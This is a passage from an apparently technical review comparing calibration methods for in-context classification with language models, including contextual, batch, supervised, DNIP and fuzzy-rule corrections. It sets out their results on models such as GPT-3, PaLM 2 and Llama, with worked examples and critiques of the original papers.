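Both corrections fix the two errors, although neither gives the true offset. Any reference value between 0.3 and 1.1 would have fixed them, because no review has a score in that range. The batch average is 0.18 too low because three of the five reviews are negative.

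A reference can also be too inaccurate to help. If "N/A" had given "positive" a probability of 0.45, contextual calibration would have raised every score by 0.2 and corrected neither error. A reference of 1.5 would have changed the predicted label for "Pleasant enough" to negative.

The formula in the batch calibration paper leaves some doubt about what to average. It must average logarithms, although it looks like an average of probabilities. Zhou and colleagues define the symbol as the model's logits (its raw scores, before conversion into probabilities) and call the correction a log-probability term. Guo and Yuan read the formula the same way, as do Bhatt and Ivanova. The paper also describes the subtraction as equivalent to dividing by an average probability, which isn't quite right because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. For the five reviews, averaging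 the probabilities gives 0.60, which is a reference of 0.43 instead of 0.62.

Averaging log-odds rather than probabilities can change the answers. In a balanced set of ten reviews, for example, two positive reviews might have log-odds of +12, the other three +1, and all five negative ones −1. The uncorrected model labels every review correctly. But the two extreme scores raise the average log-odds to 2.2, so batch calibration mislabels the three positive reviews at +1. Averaging the probabilities would give a reference of 0.2 in log-odds and no errors.

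In a collapsed model, averaging log-odds can work better than averaging probabilities. Suppose the log-odds for the positive label are 9, 9, 9 and 7 for four positive reviews and 5, 5, 5 and 2 for four negative ones, so the model calls them all positive. The average log-odds is 6.4, and using it as the reference separates the classes perfectly. Averaging the probabilities gives a reference equivalent to log-odds of only 4.0, because the review at 2 pulls the average down, so the three negative reviews at 5 are still classified as positive.

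Zhou and colleagues also say that contextual calibration rotates the decision boundary, whereas batch calibration shifts it. This difference depends only on what is plotted. Contextual calibration divides probabilities, which rotates the boundary on a plot of probabilities but shifts it on a plot of log-probabilities, as batch calibration does.

### The original results

In early tests of contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 30.0 points, which matches the rise from 43.9% to 73.9% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on news topics without demonstrations. Their detailed results include a larger gain, from 22.0% to 59.7% on the 14 topics of DBPedia. With four demonstrations, accuracy on the news topics rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and its standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Contextual calibration also performed almost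 as well as the best possible weights for the news task, which Zhao and colleagues found using labelled data.

The correction helped little where GPT-3 was already doing well. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, the largest model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%, while the 2.7-billion-parameter version's rose from 54.0% to 82.0%.

The mutual-information score also had mixed effects when the largest GPT-3 was tested without demonstrations. It raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier questions in ARC, another science test. On film reviews, accuracy was 71.4% with the mutual-information score, 75.8% with contextual calibration and 63.6% with no correction.

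Fei and colleagues then found tasks where contextual calibration failed. These are the average F1 scores on their three tweet datasets, which have strong domain-label bias:

| Model and demonstrations | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-J, 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
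| GPT-3, 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

Domain-context calibration also helped an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. With a task instruction in the prompt, its F1 was 64.1 without correction, 56.7 with contextual calibration and 68.1 with domain-context calibration.

Zhou and colleagues ran the comparison on harder tasks, most of which involve two or more pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used smaller (S) and larger (L) versions of PaLM 2, Google's main language model of 2023, with one demonstration per class. The table gives accuracy in percent. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

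| Correction | PaLM 2-S, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S, QNLI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| Contextual | 62.4 | 77.8 | 56.9 |
| Domain-context | 65.0 | 76.9 | 65.6 |
| Prototypical | 67.7 | 76.1 | 69.8 |
| Batch | 74.4 | 81.1 | 82.5 |

Unlike the other methods, prototypical calibration sorts the model's outputs for unlabelled texts into one cluster per class and then assigns each cluster a label. Accuracy can fall sharply when the clusters don't correspond to the classes. On BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions, the method lowered the larger model's average accuracy from 90.0% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across demonstrations. It also needed more than 500 unlabelled texts to become stable, while batch calibration did well with about ten.

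Batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on three of the 13 tasks, by 1.6 to 3.0 points, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that it consistently beats the uncorrected model is slightly too strong. The two larger losses were on paraphrase datasets with classes of unequal size, which a plain average doesn't allow for. Without demonstrations, the method raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, and on CB, an inference test with just 56 items, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 67.9%.

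### Why placeholders mislead

A placeholder gives the right reference only if the model responds to it as it would to a real query that contains no evidence about the label. This condition can fail in several ways.

First, the placeholder may itself be evidence for one of the labels. On three sentiment datasets, Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" made it lean towards the positive class, as we'd expect if the model treats "N/A" as slightly negative. The reference probability for "positive" is then too low, so the correction favours "positive". A longer string of "N/A" made the lean stronger, while the same number of random English words did not produce it. It isn't clear that an ideal classifier should be undecided about "N/A", since someone who writes that in place of a review may well be unhappy with the film.

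Tasks with two texts create a different problem, because replacing both the question and the sentence with "N/A" makes them identical. PaLM 2 tended to answer that one identical text follows from the other, so contextual calibration penalises that answer on every real pair, even though real pairs are hardly ever identical. This probably explains much of the 24-point loss on QNLI. Domain-context calibration, which uses random words instead, still lost 16 points on the same task. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models find accidental relations between the random strings and the demonstrations.

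Placeholders also leave out the task's vocabulary, which is why contextual calibration did so badly on the tweets. Fei and colleagues changed one feature of their method at a time to see which mattered. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved GPT-J's average performance, and using as many words as an average text improved it further. Taking the words from the task's own texts brought another large improvement. On the hate-speech tweets, the model's answers became more balanced as the strings of task words got longer, but with random English words it predicted "hate" for most tweets however long the strings were.

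### Later tests on open models

Reif and Schwartz tested contextual and domain-context calibration in their survey of 279 tasks. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all. In the instruction-tuned models, it often lowered performance and substantially worsened both bias measures. It sometimes increased bias in base models too.

Domain-context calibration did better, improving performance considerably when the prompt had few or no demonstrations, but it mostly failed to help instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Those models were already less biased, so the correction had less bias to remove, while any error in the reference value did as much harm as before.

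Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared contextual and batch calibration with their own method, which uses labelled examples. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy first and the share distance in brackets. EWoK is a set of yes–no questions about everyday situations, SNLI tests inference, and MMLU is a large collection of four-option exam questions.

| Version and dataset | No correction | Contextual | Batch |
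|---|---|---|---|
| Base, bAbI | 59.0% (0.41) | 70.8% (0.29) | 85.5% (0.10) |
| Base, EWoK | 65.9% (0.31) | 72.5% (0.03) | 71.9% (0.08) |
| Base, SNLI | 49.0% (0.33) | 60.7% (0.30) | 53.3% (0.19) |
| Base, MMLU humanities | 52.5% (0.13) | 42.5% (0.53) | 52.1% (0.14) |
| Base, MMLU social sciences | 69.7% (0.04) | 55.7% (0.39) | 69.7% (0.08) |
| Tuned, bAbI | 86.6% (0.13) | 89.4% (0.09) | 88.7% (0.02) |
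| Tuned, MMLU social sciences | 72.6% (0.02) | 71.6% (0.11) | 73.1% (0.02) |

On bAbI, contextual calibration moved the boundary in the right direction but not far enough. Accuracy cannot exceed one minus the share distance, because at least that share of the predictions must be wrong. The share distance was 0.29, so accuracy could be at most 71%, and the corrected model almost reached that limit. Nearly all its remaining errors were therefore in the same direction as before. Batch calibration gained 26.5 points by moving the boundary further.

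On the four MMLU subject groups, contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points and replaced a small bias with a large one. Bhatt and Ivanova don't explain this, but the placeholder is a likely cause. When the question is just "N/A", the letters A to D don't refer to anything, so the model's preference among them may have little to do with how it answers real questions. In that case, subtracting the preference adds a bias of the same size in the opposite direction. Batch calibration, which estimates the preference from the real questions, changed accuracy on these groups by less than one point.

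On SNLI, contextual calibration raised accuracy by 11.7 points and batch calibration by 4.3, even though contextual calibration hardly reduced the share distance. Perhaps it made the model predict a different label too rarely, and this hurt accuracy less. But averaged over all ten datasets, contextual calibration raised the base model's accuracy by 1.4 points and batch calibration by 6.5. For the tuned version, the average gains were only 0.9 and 1.3 points.

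### Correcting a collapsed model

Label collapse is the hardest test for these methods because the offset is so large. Guo and Yuan applied them to 86 combinations of model and label words, all with eight demonstrations. The model had collapsed in 45. The table shows how many of the 45 each method brought below the 80% threshold for collapse.

| Method | Rebalanced, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Mutual-information score (few-shot version) | 4 |
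| Contextual calibration | 16 |
| Domain-context calibration | 16 |
| Batch calibration | 45 |

Batch calibration's perfect score follows largely from the subtraction itself, which makes the log-odds average zero. Some must then be above zero and some below, so both labels get a good share of the answers unless a few extreme values dominate the average. This would happen even if the model ignored the queries and its scores varied at random. The effect on accuracy is more informative. Batch calibration restored accuracy in 36 of the 45 cases, and accuracy reached at least 89% in 25 of them. In those 36, the model had already been ordering the queries well, and only the boundary was in the wrong place.

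In the other nine cases, the answers became balanced but remained about as accurate as guessing. The centred scores contained no usable information about the queries, so the models had both favoured a label and failed to tell the classes apart. No other reference value could have helped much. The other methods all failed to repair eight of the nine cases. The exception was Llama-3 with "ancient" and "modern", a pair whose results changed between versions of the experiment. Cases like these would need different label words, different demonstrations or a better model.

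Contextual calibration mostly failed because it subtracted too little. In the 38 most extreme collapses, the model always favoured the label it had collapsed to when given the placeholder. But when its log-odds on the placeholder were less than 55% of its average on real queries, the correction never rebalanced the answers (0 of 18 cases). When they were at least 80%, the correction succeeded in four of five cases. For example, if a model's log-odds on real queries lie between 5 and 7 and the placeholder gives 2.7, every corrected score is still above 2, so the model still gives every query the same label.

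Contextual calibration can fail, possibly because demonstrations affect the answer to a real query more than the answer to "N/A". With "positive" and "negative" as labels, it kept LLaDA-Base's predictions balanced with up to 16 demonstrations, but with 24 the model again labelled every input positive. Guo and Yuan attribute this to the demonstrations' contribution becoming larger than the correction.

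Contextual calibration worked better on the two models that write from left to right, where it rebalanced 10 of the 19 collapses, than on the diffusion models, where it rebalanced 6 of the 26. Its low overall score therefore comes partly from the choice of models. It also disrupted 2 of the 41 combinations that had been working, while the mutual-information score disrupted 5. The latter result is consistent with a drawback of subtracting the model's answer without demonstrations, which is that it removes evidence along with bias.

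Guo and Yuan repeated the test on three new pairs of label words. Batch calibration rebalanced all 298 collapses and restored accuracy to at least 70% in 207 of them. With four news topics instead of two labels, batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapses (92%), while contextual calibration repaired 49 (5%). Contextual calibration's placeholder has to give the right reference for all four labels, and a large error in any of them can bias predictions towards a different label.

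All of these corrections apply to the label probabilities. When Guo and Yuan added the placeholder correction to the diffusion models' scores while the models were generating answers, it fixed only 4 of 96 conditions, though some of the 96 did not need fixing.

### Labels of different lengths

Most of these tests used short labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* shows that dividing by a reference becomes riskier when some labels are several tokens long and others only one. The probability of a long label is a product of several numbers below one, so it is usually tiny, and the model favours short labels. Contextual calibration can reverse this bias instead of removing it.

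Suppose that "N/A" gives the label "Sports" a probability of 0.1 and a four-token label 0.00001. A report on a football match then raises "Sports" to 0.9 and the long label to 0.0002. The model strongly favours the right answer, but contextual calibration chooses the long label because its probability has risen twentyfold, while that of "Sports" has risen only ninefold. The long label has an advantage because its probability could rise 100,000-fold before reaching 1, whereas that of "Sports" could rise only tenfold.

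Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose taking the geometric mean of each label's token probabilities before dividing by the reference. For a four-token label, the fourth root reduces the twentyfold rise to about 2.1, so "Sports" scores highest. The division is still needed because the later tokens of a label are often easy to predict from the first. If "Business" has a probability of 0.1 and the next two tokens of "Business & Finance" have 0.9 each, the geometric mean is 0.43, which is higher than a probability of 0.2 for "Sports".

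In tests on eight datasets with five demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 was 54.2 with plain probabilities, 54.7 with the geometric mean alone, 15.4 with contextual calibration of the full labels, and 63.5 with the combined method. On Banking77, which has 77 kinds of customer request, the combined method raised F1 from 37.8 to 59.5. It also helped the 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

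The method reduced F1 on the two datasets with the fewest classes, from 83.8 to 78.0 on four news topics and from 42.3 to 38.2 on five grades of sentiment. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that five demonstrations can cover all the labels of these tasks, so there was less bias to remove. The fourth root in the example suggests that taking a root also shrinks real evidence for long labels. One of the four news topics has a three-token label and the rest have one token each, so the method may have disadvantaged that class.

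Length correction doesn't help with ordinary label collapse. Guo and Yuan tried it on 15 collapsed combinations, most of which had labels of unequal length, and it repaired none of them.

### Batches and changing prompts

Batch calibration has the best record of these methods, but each answer depends on the other texts in the batch, so the same review can get different labels in different batches. When queries arrive in a stream, there are also few texts to average over for the first few. Guo and Yuan therefore see it more as a way to locate the bias than as a fix for models in use.

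Ten queries may be enough when the classes are far apart, but if two classes are equally common, a random batch of ten contains at least seven of one class about a third of the time. Suppose positive texts score 2 and negative ones −2 before any offset. A batch with seven positive texts then puts the reference 0.8 too high. Texts that score 2 are still labelled correctly, but a positive text that scores 0.5 would be labelled negative.

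Correction is also harder when a system picks new demonstrations for every query, for instance the labelled examples most similar to it, because each prompt then has its own offset. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a separate estimate for each query as requiring too much computation for many applications, and a shared estimate as not accounting for the differences between prompts. Contextual calibration would take four model runs per query instead of one, and domain-context calibration would take 21. A batch average would need no extra runs, but it would remove only the part of the bias that the prompts have in common.

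These corrections also need a fixed set of answers to compare, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, so they cannot directly correct a model that writes free text.

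## What do corrections fitted on labelled examples add?

An average over unlabelled queries mixes the model's offset with the balance of classes in the batch. For the five invented reviews, batch calibration put the offset at 0.62 instead of 0.8 because three of the five were negative. With labels, one can average the log-odds of the positive reviews (1.95) and the negative ones (−0.27) separately and take the midpoint, which is 0.84. Labels also allow other kinds of correction, because one can check whether the model's evidence favours the correct class at all, or pick the correction that scores best on a chosen measure.

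The methods differ widely in how many labels they use:

| Method | Labelled examples | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out calibration | the prompt's own demonstrations | a shift per class |
| Supervised calibration | the prompt's own demonstrations | a shift and a slope per class |
| RBCorr | about 100, balanced across classes | a shift per class |
| DNIP | 10 to 9,500 | a weight per class |
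| Fuzzy rules | 10 to 9,500 | a curve per class |
| Ensemble | hundreds to thousands | a weight or a curve per class |

### Reusing the demonstrations

Placeholders and strings of random words look nothing like the texts that models meet during instruction tuning. Reif and Schwartz suspected that this was why the corrections built on them did so little for instruction-tuned models. They wanted natural texts without having to collect any, and a few-shot prompt already contains some. The difficulty is that the model can simply copy a demonstration's label if it sees the same text again as the query. Leave-one-out calibration gets around this in five steps:

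1. Remove one demonstration from the prompt and leave the others in order.
2. Use its text as the query and record the class probabilities.
3. Do the same for every other demonstration.
4. Average the probabilities within each label, then average the results across labels.
5. Divide all later predictions by that average, as in contextual calibration.

Step 4 matters when the prompt is unbalanced. Suppose the prompt holds three positive reviews and one negative, and the model gives "positive" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 for the positive reviews and 0.45 for the negative one. The plain average is 0.75. Averaging within labels first gives 0.85 for the positive reviews and 0.45 for the negative one, and the average of those two is 0.65. If the method used the plain average as its reference, it would label a review as negative even if the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.72.

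With 8 or 16 demonstrations, leave-one-out calibration beat contextual and domain-context calibration by a wide margin on performance and on both measures of bias. It also greatly improved the instruction-tuned models, which the other two methods did not. With four demonstrations, it was often only about as good as the better of those two methods. Accuracy still differed widely between classes after leave-one-out calibration.

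Reif and Schwartz also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They trained one set of matrices per prompt, on 16 further labelled examples. Leave-one-out calibration came close to LoRA's performance and had less bias on both measures, with only 8 or 16 labels to LoRA's 24 or 32 (counting the demonstrations). LoRA raised BiasScore noticeably, but this may not mean much, because BiasScore tends to rise whenever a model becomes more confident.

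LoRA also added more running time than the calibration methods. A 7-billion-parameter model took 18 hours to run on the whole set of tasks. LoRA added 8 hours to that, while the calibration methods added between half an hour and two hours.

One weakness of the method, which its tests don't isolate, is that removing a demonstration always shifts the balance of labels in the prompt against the removed text's own label. In a prompt with four examples of each label, these shifts roughly cancel out. In a prompt with seven examples of one label and one of the other, removing the single example leaves only one label, which is when models are most biased. Half of the reference then comes from that one reading.

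### A slope as well as a shift

Every correction so far adds a constant to each label's score. This can't fix a model that tends to score a label higher when it is wrong than when it is right. Gundem and colleagues illustrate this with a two-class task on which the model is right 30% of the time. The best possible constants raise its accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, while their method, supervised calibration, reaches 80%.

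Ten invented texts reproduce those figures:

| Log-odds | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | pos | pos | pos | neg | pos | neg | pos | neg | neg | neg |

With the boundary at zero, the model labels only three of the ten texts correctly (the ones at −1.0, +0.4 and +1.2). Shifting the boundary can raise this to five at most, by moving it so far left that every text counts as positive or so far right that every text counts as negative. With the boundary across the middle of the table, only two or three are correct. Flipping the sign of the log-odds and adding 0.7, so that texts below +0.7 become positive, makes eight correct.

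Supervised calibration therefore fits two numbers per class:

corrected log-odds = *w* × log-odds + *b*

The log-odds here compare each class with one fixed reference class. The shift *b* corrects for the offset, and the slope *w* corrects for the other, query-dependent error in the Bayes' rule formula. Gundem and colleagues fit both by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the true labels most probable.

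With two classes, though, a positive slope can only move the decision boundary, which a shift can also do. If *w* is above zero, the corrected log-odds are positive exactly when the original ones exceed −*b*/*w*. Only a negative slope can change decisions in a way that a shift can't. With three or more classes, positive slopes can do so too, because they can stretch one class's scores more than another's.

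The training data again comes from the demonstrations. The method builds smaller prompts from some of them and uses the rest as queries. Four demonstrations give 12 ordered pairs, and each pair leaves two texts to classify, which makes 24 training examples. Prompts of one and three demonstrations bring the total to 60. These examples contain only four different texts, so they carry much less information than 60 separate texts would. Gundem and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet account for this.

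Two safeguards limit the damage from so little data. One penalizes a correction if it gives different answers for the same text under different small prompts. The other keeps the correction close to the model's original scores when the model did well on the texts left out of those prompts. With two classes, the second safeguard lets the correction reverse the model's answers only if the model got fewer than half of those texts right.

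Gundem and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters (Qwen2, Llama-2 and Mistral) on up to nine datasets. The table shows their results averaged over the three models. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy, no correction | Batch | Supervised | Macro-F1, no correction | Batch | Supervised |
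|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 70.9 |
| 8 | 65.1 | 67.2 | 73.2 | 56.6 | 60.5 | 70.4 |
| 16 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 72.9 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 70.4 |

(The first row leaves out two harder datasets with more than four classes, so one shouldn't compare it with the others.)

With eight or more demonstrations, supervised calibration clearly leads on both accuracy and macro-F1. With four, it has little data for estimating two numbers per class, and it leads only on macro-F1. Its accuracy was lower than batch calibration's for Qwen2 and Llama-2, and lower than the uncorrected model's for Mistral. On the hate-speech tweets, supervised calibration with four demonstrations lowered Mistral's accuracy from 57% to 42%, with a standard deviation of 17 points across sets of demonstrations.

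Contextual and domain-context calibration did suspiciously badly in this comparison. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, both scored 38.7% on the hate-speech tweets for all three models, with no variation between sets of demonstrations. That can only happen if they gave every tweet the same label. Domain-context calibration had done well on this kind of text with GPT-J and GPT-3. The label words, "non-hate" and "hate", probably differ in their number of tokens, which makes dividing by a reference risky. Whatever the cause, part of supervised calibration's lead over these two methods comes from their failure on these tweets.

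It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reversing the model's judgements. The main example is SST-5, a task with five grades of sentiment. With eight demonstrations, supervised calibration raised Qwen2's accuracy from 24% to 44%, which Gundem and colleagues credit to the negative slope. For "negative" against "very negative", the average slope was −0.19 and the average shift was −1.29. With a slope so close to zero, the model's log-odds have little effect on the result. The corrected log-odds stay below zero unless the original log-odds are under −6.8. If these averages are typical, the correction almost never prefers "negative" to "very negative", which is closer to dropping an answer than to reversing a judgement. Contextual calibration, which uses no slope, had higher accuracy on SST-5 than supervised calibration with both Llama-2 (50% against 46%) and Mistral (54% against 49%),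 although its macro-F1 was much lower.

Another part of the gain probably comes from averaging. Supervised calibration classifies a query by running it through many of the small prompts and averaging the corrected predictions. The published settings allow up to 24 prompts for each of five sizes, so one query may take up to 120 model runs. Gundem and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they averaged over more sizes. They did not apply this averaging to the methods they compared with supervised calibration.

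### One weight per class

RBCorr, from Bhatt and Ivanova, returns to a plain shift, subtracting each label's average log-probability over about 100 labelled items, split equally between the classes. Batch calibration does the same with the incoming queries, so the two should nearly agree on a balanced test. When the classes are unequal, RBCorr has the advantage that its averages don't depend on the balance of the queries.

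Lin and You's DNIP (Debiasing as Nonlinear Integer Programming) searches for the correction that gives the best results on labelled data, rather than estimating the offset. It judges those results partly by COBias.

DNIP gives each class a weight from a fixed scale, multiplies the model's class probabilities by these weights, and predicts the class with the largest product. A 10-point scale runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and Lin and You found that 30 points were enough for most of their datasets. In log-odds, multiplying by a weight adds its logarithm, so DNIP also only shifts the boundaries between classes. On a 30-point scale, the largest weight is 30 times the smallest, so the log-odds between two classes can shift by at most log 30, or 3.4. That would be too little for some collapsed models, such as LLaDA-Base, which favoured "immoral" over "moral" by 8.6.

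The search looks for the weights that minimize this sum:

error rate + *β* × COBias − *τ* × (PMI<sub>1</sub> + … + PMI<sub>N</sub>)

The settings *β* and *τ* control how much the second and third terms count. PMI is the pointwise mutual information between predicting a class and belonging to it:

PMI<sub>j</sub> = log [ share of items correctly labelled *j* / (predicted share of *j* × true share of *j*) ]

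In the third term, the share of items correctly labelled *j* divided by the predicted share of *j* is the precision of class *j*, or how often the model is right when it gives that label. The true share depends only on the data, so the weights can't change it. Apart from some smoothing to avoid zeros, the term therefore rewards high precision in every class, whereas COBias compares the classes' recall.

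Lin and You set *β* to 2.7 and *τ* to 0.2 in their timing tests, so one point of COBias counts as much as 2.7 points of error. With those settings, COBias accounts for over four fifths of the improvement in the earlier AGNews example.

The weights are hard to find because the sum changes in jumps. Raising a weight slightly usually changes nothing, until at some point it flips a prediction. The usual training methods don't work because they have no slope to follow. Trying every combination is impractical for tasks with many classes, since 14 classes with 30 possible weights for each give about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> combinations.

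Lin and You use simulated annealing, a search method that imitates the slow cooling of metal. It starts with random weights and repeatedly changes the weight of one class. If the sum falls, it keeps the change. If the sum rises by Δ, it still keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that starts high and falls by 5% at each stage. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from combinations that no single change can improve. (The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign, which would make it accept every bad change. The later papers include it.)

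With 30 possible values for each weight, the simulated annealing search took between 3 and 43 minutes per dataset on an ordinary processor. Small tasks don't need annealing. The two-class dataset RTE has only 900 combinations of weights, which a computer could try one by one in seconds, but annealing took almost nine minutes.

The table shows averages over seven datasets, before and after DNIP.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy (%) | COBias (points) |
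|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, one demonstration | 38.8 → 54.4 | 50.3 → 18.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, one demonstration | 56.8 → 68.5 | 37.2 → 14.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, one demonstration | 59.4 → 69.2 | 40.5 → 14.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, five demonstrations | 63.9 → 71.9 | 39.2 → 10.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, one demonstration per class | 61.9 → 70.7 | 25.6 → 7.5 |

The gains behind the averages are very uneven across datasets. For Llama-2-13B with one demonstration, almost half of the total gain in accuracy comes from DDI, the drug-interaction dataset, where accuracy rose from 7.2% to 40.4%. The average gain on the other six datasets was 5.9 points. Even 40.4% is a poor score on DDI, because about 83% of its test items belong to the class "negative", so always answering "negative" would score about 83%.

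These results used up to 9,500 labelled examples per dataset, but far fewer still help. With 10 examples, Llama-2-13B averaged 64.7% accuracy and 25.4 points of COBias, and with 100 it averaged 65.7% and 17.3 points. Accuracy levelled off at around 500 examples, while COBias on some datasets kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands. Lin and You also tune *β*, *τ* and the scale on separate labelled data, so the smallest example counts may understate how many labels the method needs.

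The first few labelled examples might help as much in the prompt as they do in fitting a correction. Replacing the single demonstration with one for each class takes between 2 and 14 labels on these datasets, and it lowered Llama-2-13B's COBias to 25.6 points without any correction. DNIP achieved the same reduction with 10 labels and gained more accuracy. The two methods also work well together, as the last row of the table shows.

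### Curves instead of weights

A weight scales all of a class's probabilities by the same factor. If "business" has a weight of 0.5, the correction halves both a probability of 0.9 and one of 0.2. Lin and You (2024), in *Let the Fuzzy Rule Speak*, argue that low, middle and high probabilities can need different corrections. Their method, FuRud, replaces each weight with a curve from fuzzy logic, where such curves express how well a value fits a loose description like "low" or "medium".

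For each class, simulated annealing again chooses one of 19 curves to adjust its probability. Most of the curves are triangles that rise from zero to a peak of 1 and fall back to zero, and one leaves the probability unchanged. The objective penalises errors, COBias and any class whose accuracy is below 50%.

In one example, the model gave a news story about unemployment claims a probability of 0.42 for "world" and 0.32 for "business". The curve for "world" is zero below 0.5, so 0.42 became zero. The curve for "business" peaks at 0.25 and reaches zero at 0.125 and 0.375, so 0.32 became about 0.47. This changed the prediction to "business", which was correct.

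With the same pair of curves, a story can also lose the label "business" because the model became *more* confident in it. Suppose that "world" has a probability of 0.60, which its curve turns into 0.4. If "business" has a probability of 0.25, its corrected score is 1 and it wins. If "business" has 0.36, its corrected score is only 0.12 and "world" wins. Weights can't cause this reversal. Lin and You present the curves as easier to interpret than weights, but a user would struggle to make sense of such a decision.

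The method helped a lot when the model answered with option letters. On AGNews, Llama-2-13B was strongly biased toward "B", the letter for sports, and got 99% of the sports stories right but only 12% of the business ones. After the correction, accuracy was between 59% and 70% on all four topics, and overall accuracy rose from 45% to 66%.

*Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy* (Lin, Wang and You, 2025) combines the two approaches. It gives each class either one of 30 weights or one of the 19 curves. The table compares the methods on Llama-2-13B with one demonstration. The last two columns separate DDI from the other datasets.

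| Method | Accuracy, all 7 | COBias, all 7 | Accuracy without DDI | Accuracy on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.4 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 7.2 |
| Batch calibration | 62.6 | 27.9 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| DNIP | 69.2 | 14.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 |
| Fuzzy rules, 2024 results | 72.0 | 17.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Fuzzy rules, 2025 results | 67.2 | 15.1 | 73.5 | 29.4 |
| Ensemble | 72.2 | 15.0 | 75.4 | 52.9 |

The fuzzy rules had a higher average accuracy than DNIP in 2024 only because of DDI. On the other six datasets, DNIP was 1.6 points ahead. The 2025 paper reports a much lower average for the fuzzy rules, again because of DDI, where accuracy fell by 40 points. COBias on DDI also fell, from 36.8 points to 11.8, so the researchers had probably put more emphasis on similar accuracy across classes. Choosing how strongly to favour "negative" can produce almost any accuracy up to 83% on DDI. An average that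 includes DDI therefore depends more on that choice than on the merits of curves and weights.

Without DDI, the ensemble leads DNIP by 1.4 points. It has a similar lead with other prompts, but it does worse on COBias. With five demonstrations, for instance, its COBias averaged 14.7 points, compared with 10.3 for DNIP.

When the prompt had one demonstration per class, the ensemble used plain weights for about four fifths of the classes. Lin and colleagues stress that it often used curves for the weakest class. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by answer type, a curve helped raise accuracy on the class "entity" from 4% to 76% in one run. But this doesn't show that a weight would have failed. With the same kind of prompt, overall accuracy on TREC was 82.7% for DNIP and 83.4% for the ensemble.

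Lin and colleagues report search times of 5 to 97 seconds, much less than DNIP needed, but their published settings are puzzling. They start the temperature at 200,000, lower it by 5% per stage and finish within 150 stages, when it would still be about 90. At that temperature, the search accepts a change that makes the sum worse by one point 99% of the time. It would never have cooled, and would amount to a random walk that keeps the best combination it finds. Either the actual settings were different or random search is good enough for this problem.

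The ensemble also raised the accuracy of a larger model, Llama-2-70B, on DDI from 8.8% to 63.7%, which is still below the score for always answering "negative". All the other tests of DNIP and its two successors described here used Llama-2 or the even older GPT-2-XL.

### Is this more than threshold tuning?

DNIP's 7-point lead over batch calibration shows that labelled data helps, but not that DNIP uses it well. Batch calibration is meant for people with no labelled data, so someone with 9,500 labelled texts has little reason to use it. A better comparison is threshold tuning, the standard practice of trying different decision boundaries on labelled data and keeping the one that scores best. With two classes, DNIP is threshold tuning, because it labels a text positive when the log-odds exceed the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights, and it picks that ratio on labelled data. With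 more classes, it tunes several boundaries at once.

The only other method fitted on labelled examples in the original comparison was a small neural network that took the same class probabilities as input. Lin and You report that it worked poorly. However, they trained it towards the same objective as DNIP. That objective changes in jumps, which is why they needed annealing, and a network trained in the usual way would need a smooth substitute. Logistic regression on the log-probabilities already uses a smooth objective, takes seconds to fit and would have been a fairer test. With thousands of labels, one could also train a conventional text classifier and do without the prompt.

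Lin and You anticipate part of this objection in an appendix, and repeat their reply in the paper on fuzzy rules. They argue that the resemblance to older corrections is superficial because uneven class accuracies come from unbalanced training data in a conventional classifier, but from the prompt and pretraining in a prompted language model.

The difference is real, but it does not affect the method. DNIP's only inputs are a table of class probabilities and the true labels, so it would run the same way on probabilities from a conventional classifier. The cause does affect how long a correction lasts, because a new prompt brings a new offset and the weights then need refitting. A tuned threshold would also need refitting in that case.

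The DNIP paper also argues that label-free corrections may miss biases from pretraining, since they measure the offset with a prompt. This argument is unconvincing because a placeholder or a batch of real queries goes through the same model with the same label words, so any preference from pretraining affects those probabilities as well. The paper's stronger argument is that label-free methods estimate each class's offset without considering the resulting class accuracies, which DNIP directly tries to equalize. DNIP's main novelty is therefore its objective, and one could also tune ordinary thresholds for it.

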